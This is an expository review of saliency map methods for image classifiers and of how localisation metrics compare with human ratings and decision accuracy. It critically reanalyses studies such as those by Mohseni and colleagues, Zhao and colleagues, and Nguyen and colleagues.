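# Localisation metrics and human preference for saliency maps

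## What saliency maps show and how localisation and preference are measured

A saliency map scores each pixel or region of an input by its importance to a model's output. Researchers most often make one for an image classifier, a program that takes a photograph and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of labels, such as "boat" or "husky". They usually display the map as a heatmap over the photograph, with the highest scores in red. The map is meant to show people what the classifier relied on. Modern classifiers are neural networks with millions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell by reading those numbers why the classifier labelled a particular photograph "boat".

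Many methods produce saliency maps, and their maps can differ considerably even for the same photograph and classifier. To choose between them, researchers often use a localisation metric, which scores how well a map coincides with an annotated region, usually the outline of the labelled object or a box around it. Alternatively, they can show the maps to people and find out which ones people like, trust or can use. Localisation metrics take far less work, because one set of annotations can be used to score any number of maps, so it would be convenient if they predicted what people prefer.

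Much of the confusion about saliency maps comes from failing to distinguish a map's overlap with an annotated region, its agreement with the evidence the model used, and people's preference for it. A map can do well on any one of these and badly on the other two.

### How four methods produce a map

*A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes an image classifier as two parts. A feature extractor $f$ turns the image $x$ into features, and a classifier head $g$ turns the features into a predicted label, so $\hat{y} = g(f(x))$. Most work on saliency maps uses convolutional networks, in which the feature extractor is a stack of layers that slide small filters across the image. Each filter in the last layer produces a coarse grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs.

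Grad-CAM builds its saliency map out of those grids. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start from $y^c$, the network's raw score for class $c$, and compute how much it would change with a small change at each position of each feature map $A^k$. The average of these gradients over the $Z$ positions is the weight of that feature map, and the saliency map is the weighted sum:

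$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The ReLU function sets negative values to zero, so only positions that count in favour of the class remain. For VGG-16, a widely used network, the resulting map has 14 × 14 cells. Stretching it to the size of the photograph makes Grad-CAM maps look like soft blobs. The computation needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass through the network, but it requires access to the network's internals.

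LIME needs only a classifier's inputs and outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, cut the image into superpixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels, and make many variants with a random selection of superpixels greyed out. They record the classifier's output for each variant and fit a linear model, giving more weight to variants that resemble the original. Each superpixel's coefficient in this model is its importance, and the viewer sees perhaps the ten most important patches. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a list of patches cannot express some rules, such as labelling every sepia-toned photograph "retro".

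SHAP also switches superpixels on and off when the input is an image, but it scores them by a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give superpixel $i$, out of the set $F$ of all superpixels, its Shapley value:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

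Here $f(S)$ is the model's output when only the superpixels in $S$ are present, so $\phi_i$ is the average gain from adding $i$, over all orders in which the superpixels could be added. Suppose a picture has two superpixels, a boat and the water, and the probability of "boat" is 0.1 with neither, 0.2 with the boat alone, 0.7 with the water alone and 0.9 with both. Adding the water gains 0.6 if it comes first and 0.7 if it comes second, so its value is 0.65. The boat's value is 0.15, and the two values sum to 0.8, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9. With $M$ superpixels there are $2^M$ subsets, too many to try, so Lundberg and Lee estimate the values with a weighted linear regression called Kernel SHAP. Kernel SHAP is LIME with different weights on the variants. They show that LIME's own weights, chosen by rule of thumb, do not recover the Shapley values.

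RISE does away with superpixels. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, generate thousands of random masks (4,000 for VGG-16, and 8,000 for ResNet-50, another standard network). Each mask starts as a 7 × 7 grid of on and off cells, which they enlarge smoothly to the size of the image and shift by a random amount. They multiply the image by each mask $M_i$, run the classifier on the result to get an output $w_i$, and average the $n$ masks with these outputs as weights:

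$$S(p) = \frac{w_1 M_1(p) + w_2 M_2(p) + \dots + w_n M_n(p)}{n\,\bar{m}}$$

Here $\bar{m}$ is the average value of a mask, which corrects for how much of the image the masks leave visible. A pixel $p$ gets a high score if the output tended to be high when that pixel was visible. In one of their examples, ResNet-50 detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. The method takes a great deal of computation, and sampling sometimes leaves noise in the background.

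### Scores against an annotated region

$S(p)$ is a map's score at pixel $p$, rescaled so that the lowest score in the map is 0 and the highest is 1. $G$ is the annotated region, with $G(p) = 1$ inside it and 0 outside, and $N$ is the number of pixels.

The pointing game, which *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced, uses only the highest point of the map. If that point lies inside the annotated region the map counts as a hit, and otherwise as a miss:

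$$\text{hit} \iff \arg\max_p S(p) \in G, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits}+\text{misses}}$$

Researchers compute the accuracy for each object category and then average over categories. The original version also widened the annotated region by a margin of 15 pixels, to be fair to methods with very coarse maps. A pointing score means little without a baseline from the same images, because always pointing at the centre can score well. On PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of photographs with boxes around the objects, the centre scores 69.5%. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a saliency method, scored 68.1% there with one of the networks in the comparison. On a harder subset, with smaller objects and at least one object of another category, the centre's score drops to 42.6%.

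Energy share takes in the whole map. *Score-CAM* (2019) proposed it under the name "energy-based pointing game", and *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) gives the formula in its clean form:

$$\text{energy share} = \frac{\sum_{p\in G} S(p)}{\sum_{p} S(p)}$$

A map that spread its score evenly over the picture would get an energy share equal to the object's share of the area, so large objects raise every method's score. The *Score-CAM* experiment excluded, for convenience, images in which the object covers more than half the picture, and kept only those with a single box for the target class. Differences between related methods can be small. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* reports averages from 47.8% to 52.4% for six methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

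Intersection over union (IoU) first turns the map into a region by keeping the pixels at or above a threshold $t$:

$$M_t = \{p : S(p)\ge t\}, \qquad \text{IoU}_t = \frac{|M_t\cap G|}{|M_t\cup G|}$$

Researchers choose the threshold themselves. Selvaraju and colleagues set it at 15% of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region above it. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* tuned the threshold for each method on separate images, then counted a box as correct if its IoU with the annotated box was at least 0.5. This 0.5 is the overlap required between the boxes and is separate from the threshold on the map.

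Mean absolute error (MAE) needs no threshold. It compares the map with the mask pixel by pixel, and lower is better:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p |S(p) - G(p)|$$

Since every pixel counts equally, a blank map has an error equal to the object's share of the picture. For a small object that is already a flattering number. (All four scores apply to a single image; researchers who work on video extend them over time.)

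An invented example shows how much these scores can conflict. A picture has 4 × 4 cells, and the object fills four of them. Map A has a value of 1.0 in one object cell and 0 everywhere else. Map B has 0.8 in all four object cells, 1.0 in one background cell, 0.2 in three other background cells and 0 in the remaining eight.

| Metric | Map A | Map B | Better map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | hit | miss | A |
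| Energy share | 1.0 / 1.0 = 1.00 | 3.2 / 4.8 = 0.67 | A |
| IoU at threshold 0.5 | 1 / 4 = 0.25 | 4 / 5 = 0.80 | B |
| MAE (lower is better) | 3.0 / 16 = 0.19 | 2.4 / 16 = 0.15 | B |

Map A is precise but leaves out three quarters of the object. Map B covers the object but also highlights one cell outside it, and that cell has the map's highest value. Which map localises better depends on which error one considers worse.

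The same reversal occurs with real methods. Excitation backprop, the saliency method behind the original pointing game, has a plain version and a contrastive version that subtracts the evidence against the class. With the GoogLeNet network, the contrastive version scored 85.1% in the pointing game on PASCAL VOC, and the plain version scored 79.3%. When the task was to draw a box around the main object in ImageNet photographs, the contrastive version failed on 57.0% of them and the plain version on 38.7%. The contrastive map tends to mark only the most distinctive part of an object, which is enough for pointing but not for drawing a box around the whole object. A study that reports agreement between "localisation" and preference has therefore tested one particular localisation metric. The choice of metric matters because people who rated maps of animal photographs minded missing regions more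 than superfluous ones.

### Scores against the model

Anyone with the finished map and the annotation mask can compute all four of these metrics without the model. Deletion and insertion require no annotation, but the researcher has to run the classifier again on altered images.

For deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues remove pixels in order of importance, a fixed number at a time, by setting them to a constant value, and record the probability of the class after each step. For insertion they start from a heavily blurred copy and restore the original pixels in the same order. If $I_{-q}$ is the image without its most important fraction $q$ of pixels, and $I_{+q}$ is the blurred image with that fraction restored, the scores are the areas under the two curves:

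$$\text{deletion} = \int_0^1 f(I_{-q})\,dq, \qquad \text{insertion} = \int_0^1 f(I_{+q})\,dq$$

A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. The deletion score is low because removing the right pixels makes the probability drop sharply early on. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. The insertion test uses a blurred image because the classifier may predict a balloon if an oval patch is revealed on a blank canvas.

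That balloon is an example of a general problem. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, plotted a network's internal representations of partly masked photographs and found that masking 40% of the image was enough to move them far from those of ordinary test images. The classifier never learned to handle such pictures, so its output on them may be a poor guide to how it treated the original. Gomez and colleagues also point out that the deletion and insertion tests use only the order of the scores. When they sharpened a saliency map in steps from a broad glow to a narrow spot, without changing the ranking of the pixels, its deletion and insertion scores did not change. This matters for any comparison with human preference, because a viewer will surely see a difference between the glow and the spot that these two metrics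 cannot detect.

The deletion and insertion tests don't agree well with each other. Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) report in *EvalAttAI* that the two gave contradictory results on both natural and medical images. They still check the model more directly than comparing a saliency map with an object's outline does, but a good score is far from proof that the map shows what the model relies on.

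### Why an object's outline is not the model's evidence

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model relied on, and plausibility is how well it matches what a person expects or finds convincing. Localisation metrics measure plausibility, because a person drew the region around what people take to be the object.

A classifier may recognise boats by the water around them, perhaps because nearly every boat in its training photographs was afloat. If the boat fills four cells of the 4 × 4 grid and the water that the classifier uses fills four others, a perfectly faithful map scores 1.0 in the water cells and 0 elsewhere. This map misses in the pointing game, its energy share and IoU are both 0, and its MAE is 0.50, twice that of a blank map. A second map that marks the boat exactly gets a perfect result on all four metrics, although the classifier used none of those cells.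 A program that finds boats could have drawn this second map without access to the classifier.

Deletion does distinguish the faithful map from the outline. Suppose the probability of "boat" is 0.9 with all the water visible and falls in proportion as water cells are removed. Removing cells in the order given by the faithful map brings the probability to zero after four of the sixteen cells, and the area under the curve is 0.11. In the order given by the outline, the first four removals change nothing, and the area is 0.34 even if the water cells come next.

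Petsiuk and colleagues make the same argument with the example of a car on a road. If the classifier used the road, a metric that compares the map with a box around the car will score a correct map as wrong. They concede that a good map should do well in the pointing game if the classifier has learned to rely on objects. This is the best defence of localisation metrics, but it requires already knowing that the classifier relies on the object, and finding out whether it does is usually the reason for making the map. A low score alone could mean that the map is bad or that the classifier relies on something other than the object.

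Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further images, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of what the animal looked like. A useful saliency map for this classifier would mark the snow, and would therefore score poorly when compared with an outline of the animal.

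Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps with both the model's evidence and human attention. As a stand-in for the model's evidence, they used occlusion maps, which record how much the class score changes when a patch of the image is covered. Grad-CAM's rank correlation with these maps was 0.254, compared with 0.168 for guided backpropagation, an older gradient method. In a separate task, where a model answers questions about pictures, they compared Grad-CAM with human attention maps, which mark the regions people looked at to answer the same question. The correlation was 0.136, which is above chance. Both Grad-CAM correlations are low, so its maps are not close copies of either the model's evidence or a person's.

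Authors do not always distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. Lundberg and Lee, for instance, count better agreement with human intuition in user studies as a point in favour of their method, but such agreement is evidence of plausibility. Nielsen and colleagues warn that the more reasonable-looking explanation may misrepresent the features the model uses. They found that networks trained to withstand noise gave more convincing maps, but these maps did not generally do better on their test of faithfulness.

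### What studies ask of people

In the simplest design, a participant sees one map and rates how well it explains the label, say from 1 to 5. In a ranking or a forced choice, the participant sees several maps of the same picture and orders them or picks one, which is preference in the strict sense. Forced choice avoids the problem that some people give fives freely and others never do, but it doesn't measure how good the maps are, so the winner may be only the least bad.

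Other studies have people judge the model instead of the map. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 online workers explanations from two networks that had both labelled the picture correctly, and asked them to rate which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to +2. On average, the workers favoured the more accurate network, by 1.27 points with Guided Grad-CAM (a high-resolution variant of Grad-CAM) and by 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

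Trust is an awkward thing to maximise, though. In the husky experiment, 10 of 27 participants trusted the classifier before they saw explanations, and 3 did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue went from 12 to 25. The explanations worked *because* trust fell. A study that scored its maps by how much trust they produced would have called this a failure. (The same 27 people answered both times, so a second look at the pictures may account for some of the change.)

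Forward simulation and error detection tasks have right answers, unlike ratings and preferences. In forward simulation, people use explanations to predict the model's output; Gomez and colleagues cite a study by Alqaraawi and others that used this task. In error detection, people must notice that the model is wrong or has learned something it should not have, as with the snow. But not every task with a right answer tests understanding of the model. Gomez and colleagues also describe an experiment in which researchers covered the most salient areas of an image and asked people to name the object. People fail when the covered areas hide the object, so the task is close to another localisation metric, with a person used in place of the mask.

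These designs can easily give different answers about the same maps. A viewer who knows the label can see whether the red patch is on the boat, and will probably rate the map accordingly. To predict its next mistake, the viewer needs to know whether the classifier uses the water. A map's appearance matters too. Selvaraju and colleagues took photographs containing two kinds of object, made a map for one of them, and had 43 workers say which one it showed. The workers were right 44% of the time with guided backpropagation, which is worse than chance, and 53% with deconvolution, a related method, even though Selvaraju and colleagues found the guided backpropagation maps more pleasing. The same scores can also be shown as a coloured overlay or as a mask that hides the unimportant parts, and Gomez and colleagues regard that choice as an open question.

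### Correlation across images and across methods

Suppose a study has both a localisation score and a human rating for every map. There are two ways to correlate them.

To correlate localisation scores with human ratings across methods, the researcher averages each method's scores over all the images and checks whether methods with higher scores also get higher ratings. This correlation is the relevant one for choosing a method. To correlate them across images, the researcher holds the method fixed and checks whether people give higher ratings to the maps that score higher. This correlation is the relevant one for deciding whether to trust a single map's score. Either correlation can be high while the other is zero or negative.

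Results in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations* (Vandersmissen and Oramas, 2024) show this for pairs of metrics, rather than a metric and a rating. Vandersmissen and Oramas ran eight saliency methods on ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50. Across images within each method, the pointing game had a weak negative correlation with insertion, between −0.13 and −0.22, and almost none with deletion. They conclude that the pointing game is a poor way to judge explanations. However, ranking the eight methods by the paper's average scores gives a correlation of +0.50 between the pointing game and insertion.

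Correlations across images can mislead because some images are easier than others. Vandersmissen and Oramas found that insertion and deletion were strongly negatively correlated, at −0.64 to −0.72 after both scores were oriented in the same direction, and they infer that the metrics encode opposite ideas of a good explanation. That may be right, but the correlation could also arise because they computed every score for the correct label, whether or not the network had chosen it. When the network gives that label a low probability, both curves stay low throughout, which counts as bad on insertion and good on deletion. Human ratings are open to the same effect. If people like any map of a large animal in the middle of the frame, and localisation scores are also high on such pictures, ratings and scores will correlate even if the metric does not predict which of two maps of the same picture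 people would choose. Comparing maps of the same picture avoids this problem.

Correlations across methods are weak evidence because there are so few methods. With eight methods, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the correlation of +0.50 could well be due to chance. Selvaraju and colleagues used only four kinds of map in their experiment on naming the object.

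## Ratings of saliency maps on animal photographs compared with object outlines

Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, compared localisation scores with human ratings of saliency maps for 100 photographs of cats and dogs from PASCAL VOC. They made a Grad-CAM map for each photograph with VGG-19, a slightly deeper version of VGG-16, scored it against two annotations of the animal, and had online workers rate it. They used the same saliency method throughout, so their correlations are across images.

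### Two annotations and one question

One annotation was the animal's outline, which two of the researchers drew. The other was a human attention map. For each photograph, ten online workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk circled the areas that they thought best explained the label. A pixel's value in the map rose with the number of workers who circled it. Workers tended to pick faces, so the map usually gives a dog's eyes more weight than its tail, while the outline weights them equally.

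Mohseni and colleagues then trimmed each human attention map to the outline, to correct for unsteady hands. This also removed any background that a worker had circled on purpose, such as a lead or a food bowl. The trimmed map is a shaded version of the outline, so a saliency map that marks the lead loses points against both annotations, even if the classifier relied on the lead.

The localisation score was 1 − MAE, so higher is better. Each of 200 workers saw 14 photographs with a label and a heatmap, and rated every heatmap from 1 to 10. Mohseni and colleagues discarded each worker's first four ratings, which served as practice and attention checks, leaving about 20 ratings per photograph.

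Workers were told that a heatmap marks the parts the AI used for its decision, but were asked "how good" the AI is at explaining the cat or dog in the image. They knew the label but not what the classifier had used, so they could judge little except whether the red area lay on the animal. That is a judgement of overlap, so ratings and localisation scores should agree better here than almost anywhere else.

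### The correlations

The ratings agreed only weakly with the object outlines. Squaring the correlation between two quantities gives the share of the variance in one that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for.

| Annotation | Correlation with ratings | Share of variance | Printed p-value | p-value expected with 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object outline | 0.268 | 7% | < 0.001 | 0.007 |
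| Human attention map | 0.428 | 18% | 0.002 | < 0.001 |

The printed p-values look swapped, since on the same images the larger correlation should have the smaller p-value. Switching them does not fully fix the table, because a correlation of 0.268 would give a p-value of 0.007, not 0.002. The 0.268 may also be an error. It is also the intercept of the regression line for the outline, which has a slope of 0.313, and in the paper's two other correlations of this kind, the slope and the correlation are equal. If that holds here, the correlation with the outline is 0.313, which fits a p-value of 0.002 and accounts for 10% of the variance. Readers cannot easily check this, because *ML Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark* (Mohseni, Block and Ragan, 2020), the public data page, lists the annotations but no file of ratings.

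Whichever figure is right, the outline score leaves about nine tenths of the variance in ratings unexplained. The human attention map did better, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The scores from the two annotations correlate at 0.896, and a standard test for correlations that share a variable gives a p-value below 0.01 even if the outline's correlation is 0.313. A likely reason is that a map can do well against the outline by covering a dog's body without its head. The raters probably noticed that such a map misses the face, which the annotators considered most important.

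The correlation may be weak partly because of the measurements. An average of 20 ratings is still noisy, and noise lowers any correlation. The workers also used only part of the scale, never rating a map below 3, although several maps had localisation scores under 0.3. Most of these maps were for photographs with more than one cat or dog, and marked only one of the animals. Mohseni and colleagues suspect that the workers weren't paying attention. But the ratings may have been reasonable, since one cat is enough to justify the label "cat", while the outline score counts the other cats as misses.

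MAE also gives a blank map a good score when the animal is small. Another localisation metric might have matched the same ratings better or worse, but the study did not compare them with the pointing game, energy share or IoU.

The correlation of 0.27 shows that the score of a single Grad-CAM map is a poor guide to how people will rate that map, but it does not show that people would rank saliency methods differently from a localisation metric. Suppose one method's maps have an average score of 0.8 and an average rating of 7, and another's have 0.5 and 4. Scores and ratings could still correlate at only 0.27 within each method, because so much else about a photograph affects the rating. Averaging over 100 photographs would remove most of that variation, and the method with the higher average score would be the one people prefer. The same correlation within each method is equally possible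 when the metric favours the method people like less.

### Missed regions and superfluous ones

To look for patterns in the disagreement, Mohseni and colleagues split the error into two types. False-positive error comes from background pixels that the map marks, and false-negative error comes from object pixels that it misses. They formed one group of photographs with high false-positive error and another with high false-negative error, and fitted a line relating error to rating in each. The slope was −0.121 in the false-positive group and −0.306 in the false-negative group, a significant difference. They conclude that people are more critical of a map that misses part of the animal than of one that marks some of the background.

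The conclusion is plausible, but the slopes support it only weakly. Error was on the vertical axis, so a steeper line can mean just that errors varied more in that group. The intercepts, 0.525 for misses and 0.265 for background, suggest that the misses were larger to begin with. If ratings run from 0 to 1, as the printed numbers imply, the line for misses falls by 58% of its starting value over the full range and the line for background by 46%, a much smaller contrast than the one between the slopes. The two groups also contained different photographs. Several of those with superfluous background showed small animals, and people may rate such photographs differently for other reasons.

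If the conclusion is right, people would rate map B above map A in the 4 × 4 grid example. Map A marks a single object cell, and its total error of 3.0 comes entirely from misses. Map B covers the object and spills over, with an error of 0.8 from misses and 1.6 from background. Counting misses double would make the totals 6.0 for A and 3.2 for B. The pointing game and energy share both favour A, so their ranking of the two maps would be the reverse of people's.

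Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, provide better evidence, because they sorted maps by type of error in advance. They took photographs from ImageNet with exact object outlines and made Grad-CAM maps with ResNet-50. After thresholding each map, they computed what share of the object it covered and what share of the marked area lay on the object:

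| Type of map | Share of object covered | Share of marked area on the object |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimating | at least 75% | at most 25% |
| Underestimating | at most 25% | at least 75% |
| Partial | 35–65% | 35–65% |

Ninety people took part, 49 from the recruitment site Prolific and 41 college students. Each judged 60 maps, 20 of each type. For every map, the participant saw nine versions in a 3 × 3 grid, drawn with different display settings, and selected all those that faithfully captured the object, or none. The instructions gave three criteria for judging overlap: the marked area should mostly cover the object, mostly stay within it, and include its most characteristic parts. Zhao and colleagues made maps for the network's five most likely labels, so some maps were for a label other than the object in question. A participant could rightly reject such a map even if it marked exactly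 what the network had used for that other label.

On average, participants accepted 3.59 of the nine versions when the map overestimated the object and 2.41 when it underestimated it. IoU cannot register this difference. A map that covers 80% of the object, with 20% of its marked area on the object, has an IoU of 0.19. If the two percentages change places, the IoU is still 0.19. Overestimating maps also did better than partial ones, even though a partial map nearly always has the higher IoU under these definitions. (The averages come from a statistical model that adjusts for IoU, so the raw counts for partial maps may look different.)

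However, the number of accepted versions is an indirect measure of how forgiving people are, because it also depends on how many of the nine cut-off settings gave a good fit. Raising the cut-off shrinks the visible area of an overestimating map towards the object, and lowering it enlarges the area of an underestimating one. Zhao and colleagues also chose maps that fit the object imperfectly, on which judgements are likely to vary. The type of error should matter less for maps that clearly fit or clearly miss.

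People show a similar preference when they judge boxes around objects. In *Humans disagree with the IoU for measuring object detector localization error*, Strafforello, Rajasekar and colleagues (2022) surveyed more than 70 people, mostly colleagues and peers. Participants compared a box that was too small with one that was too large, both with the same IoU. At IoUs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, they preferred the large box for objects of every size. At 0.9, many had no preference because the boxes looked almost alike. When a box of the right size was shifted to one side of an asymmetrical object, participants preferred it to cover the front, which fits the importance of faces in the human attention maps.

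In a follow-up with 123 people, Strafforello, Kayhan and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Object Detector Bounding Boxes with Human Preference*, used boxes from real object detectors, programs that find and label objects in a picture. They enlarged or shrank each box and let people choose the versions that best identified the object. People preferred boxes with 1.5 or 2 times the original area to the detector's own. Average precision, the standard score for detectors, accepts a box only if its IoU with the annotated box is high enough. For one detector, Faster R-CNN, average precision fell from 36.7% to 5.5% when the boxes had 1.5 times the area and to zero when they had twice the area.

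This gap between a localisation metric and preference applies only partly to saliency maps. A box that is too large still frames the object without implying that every pixel inside is important, but a saliency map that spreads over the grass suggests that the grass mattered to the classifier. Still, people tended to prefer generous coverage in all of these studies, and a scoring model trained on people's ratings of explanations also gave higher scores to large maps.

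### Smoothness, display and colour

Mohseni and colleagues repeated their rating study with LIME maps of the same photographs and the same classifier. LIME's superpixels look chunkier than Grad-CAM's smooth blobs. Ratings fell less steeply with error for LIME (slope −0.428) than for Grad-CAM (−0.607), and the difference was significant. The slopes should be the same if people judged only how well a map fits the annotation. At an error of 0.5, the fitted lines give a rating of 0.74 for Grad-CAM and 0.68 for LIME, on a scale from 0 to 1. Mohseni and colleagues interpret this as a possible bias against the look of LIME maps.

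The line labelled LIME is, within rounding, the mirror image of the line the paper gives earlier for Grad-CAM scores against the human attention maps, so the labels may be the wrong way round. If they are, people were more lenient towards LIME at that level of error. The paper's discussion does state that LIME maps received lower ratings, but it reports no averages. In any case, LIME and Grad-CAM maps differ in which parts of a photograph they mark as well as in how they look, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of smoothness.

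Showing the same map in several ways comes closer to isolating the effect of appearance. Zhao and colleagues assigned 30 participants to each of three displays: a mask that shows only the pixels above a cut-off, contour lines, and a heatmap. The display had no significant effect on its own, but it changed how much a better fit increased acceptance. Each rise of 0.1 in IoU added about 0.85 accepted versions with contours, 0.80 with heatmaps and 0.44 with masks. For overestimating maps, participants accepted 4.24 versions with contours, 3.90 with heatmaps and 2.63 with masks.

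This is probably because viewers can discount faint areas in a heatmap. With one map of a polar bear, a participant who saw heatmaps accepted six of the nine versions, apparently overlooking the dim glow around the bear and a dark gap at its waist. A participant who saw masks accepted three, since a mask makes the gap look like a hole. People also accepted higher cut-offs when a map overestimated the object and lower ones when it underestimated it. The same saliency map can therefore pass or fail depending on how a researcher draws it, even though its localisation score stays the same.

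People also seem to accept tidier maps more readily. Zhao and colleagues measured each map's entropy, which is low when the values are nearly all-or-nothing and high when there are many different levels. People accepted overestimating maps with high entropy less than simpler ones. Averaged over all types of map, the effect was smaller than its margin of error, but a separate analysis of individual versions found a clear effect for masks and contours. People also accepted more versions when the object had a more complex outline.

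Zhao and colleagues kept the colour scale fixed. Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) varied it in *See What I Mean?*, a study in which 455 people answered questions about heatmaps from LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation), Grad-CAM and LIME. They compared two common blue-to-red scales with Cividis, a scale designed for people with colour vision deficiency. Participants with visual impairments performed about as well as the others but felt less confident, and Cividis did not close this gap and sometimes widened it. Colour can therefore change how people experience a heatmap without improving their performance. Overall, participants were right 51% of the time but reported an average confidence of 73%, so their confidence is a poor guide to whether the heatmaps helped them. Participants were not asked which maps were good, so we don't know how much colour would change ratings like those for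 the cat and dog photographs.

Smoothness does not fully explain people's preferences, because they also rate methods differently when both produce connected regions. *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* (Müller, Thoß and colleagues, 2023) compared Grad-CAM with XRAI, which builds its maps from whole regions of the image. Participants saw only the parts of a photograph that each method had marked as most important. In one experiment they rated these parts, and in two others they had to name what the photograph showed. In both the ratings and the naming results, Grad-CAM did well on indoor scenes and landscapes and badly on single objects, while XRAI did the reverse. A ranking of methods based only on cats and dogs could easily be reversed on photographs of kitchens or deserts.

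## Localisation scores and the accuracy of people who use the maps

People can dislike a saliency map and still make better decisions with it, so some researchers count correct answers instead of collecting ratings. A common measure is human–AI team accuracy, the share of cases that people get right when they see the model's answer and perhaps an explanation. This is more objective than a rating, but it depends on how much people already know and how often the model is wrong in the test.

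Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, measured team accuracy with 320 online participants and checked whether localisation metrics predicted it.

### Accepting or rejecting a label

For each question, participants saw a photograph with the top label from ResNet-34 (a smaller relative of ResNet-50) and the network's confidence in that label, then accepted or rejected the label. Before each question, they read a definition of the label and looked at three typical photographs of it. One group of 161 participants judged ImageNet photographs, which show all kinds of objects, and another group of 159 judged photographs from Stanford Dogs, which covers 120 breeds.

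One group got no further help. Two groups saw a saliency map of the network, one group's made with Grad-CAM and the other's with extremal perturbation (EP), which searches for small sets of pixels that maximise the network's score for the label. Another group saw a salient-object map (SOD) from a separate program, which finds the most conspicuous object in a picture without using ResNet-34. The last group saw three nearest neighbours, the training photographs with the predicted label that the network represents most similarly to the photograph in question. Each group had 30 to 35 people per dataset, and each person gave 30 answers that counted.

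For each dataset, Nguyen and colleagues used 150 photographs that the network classified correctly, 150 that it got wrong, and 150 adversarial ones, whose pixels they had changed slightly to make the network misclassify them.

| What people saw besides the label | ImageNet, all | ImageNet, adversarial | Dogs, all | Dogs, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 71% | 61.7% | 68% |
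| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 70% | 60.6% | 65% |
| Confidence and EP | 73.9% | 75% | 56.7% | 59% |
| Confidence and SOD | 72.1% | 72% | 61.7% | 67% |
| Confidence and neighbours | 76.1% | 75% | 57.2% | 58% |

(The adversarial columns are worked back from the paper's averages, assuming that a third of the answers concerned adversarial images. They may be off by a point or so.)

On ImageNet, people did significantly better with neighbours than with Grad-CAM or SOD. The three kinds of map did not differ significantly from one another. People scored 0.1 points higher with Grad-CAM than with confidence alone, with a margin of error of about 4 points, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit or harm. On Stanford Dogs, people did significantly worse with EP or neighbours than with confidence alone.

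Neighbours probably helped on ImageNet because they let people compare the photograph with other images. In one example, the network labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet", and the neighbours showed blue and orange plumage that the bird in the photograph lacked. A saliency map usually marks the bird whether the label is right or wrong. But most participants could not tell similar dog breeds apart, so neighbours from the wrong breed seemed to confirm the wrong label. When the network labelled a collie "Shetland sheepdog", Grad-CAM and EP marked the face, and the neighbours showed near-identical dogs.

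Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 researchers who knew these methods well. The six who used neighbours averaged 76.7% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for the five who used Grad-CAM. Nguyen and colleagues call this difference significant, but a t-test on the reported averages gives a p-value of about 0.09.

### Better decisions or more acceptance

A person who rejected every label would have been right about two thirds of the time in this experiment, because the network was wrong on two thirds of the images. That beats every group on Stanford Dogs. The test therefore rewards suspicion, and anything that makes people more trusting will look harmful. Splitting the answers on ordinary photographs by whether the network was right shows how much this matters:

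| What people saw besides the label | ImageNet: correct labels accepted | ImageNet: wrong labels rejected | Dogs: correct labels accepted | Dogs: wrong labels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 85.6% | 60.8% | 75.1% | 41.7% |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 89.1% | 59.4% | 77.9% | 39.5% |
| Confidence and EP | 86.7% | 60.3% | 79.0% | 32.5% |
| Confidence and SOD | 83.8% | 60.4% | 71.2% | 46.2% |
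| Confidence and neighbours | 89.3% | 63.3% | 79.6% | 33.0% |

On Stanford Dogs, Grad-CAM made people slightly more willing to accept a label, right or wrong, and SOD made them less willing. Neither map made people noticeably better at telling right labels from wrong ones, since the average of the two Dogs columns is between 58% and 59% for confidence alone, Grad-CAM and SOD. People accepted labels most often with EP and neighbours, where the average was slightly lower, at about 56%.

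The network is right much more often in ordinary use, so Nguyen and colleagues also weighted the answers by how common each kind of photograph is in the full datasets, leaving out adversarial photographs. On Stanford Dogs, people shown neighbours then scored highest, at 82.9%. The network alone scored 81.1%, with its label accepted whenever its confidence was at least 0.5. Whether neighbours were the best aid or among the worst therefore depended on how often the network erred.

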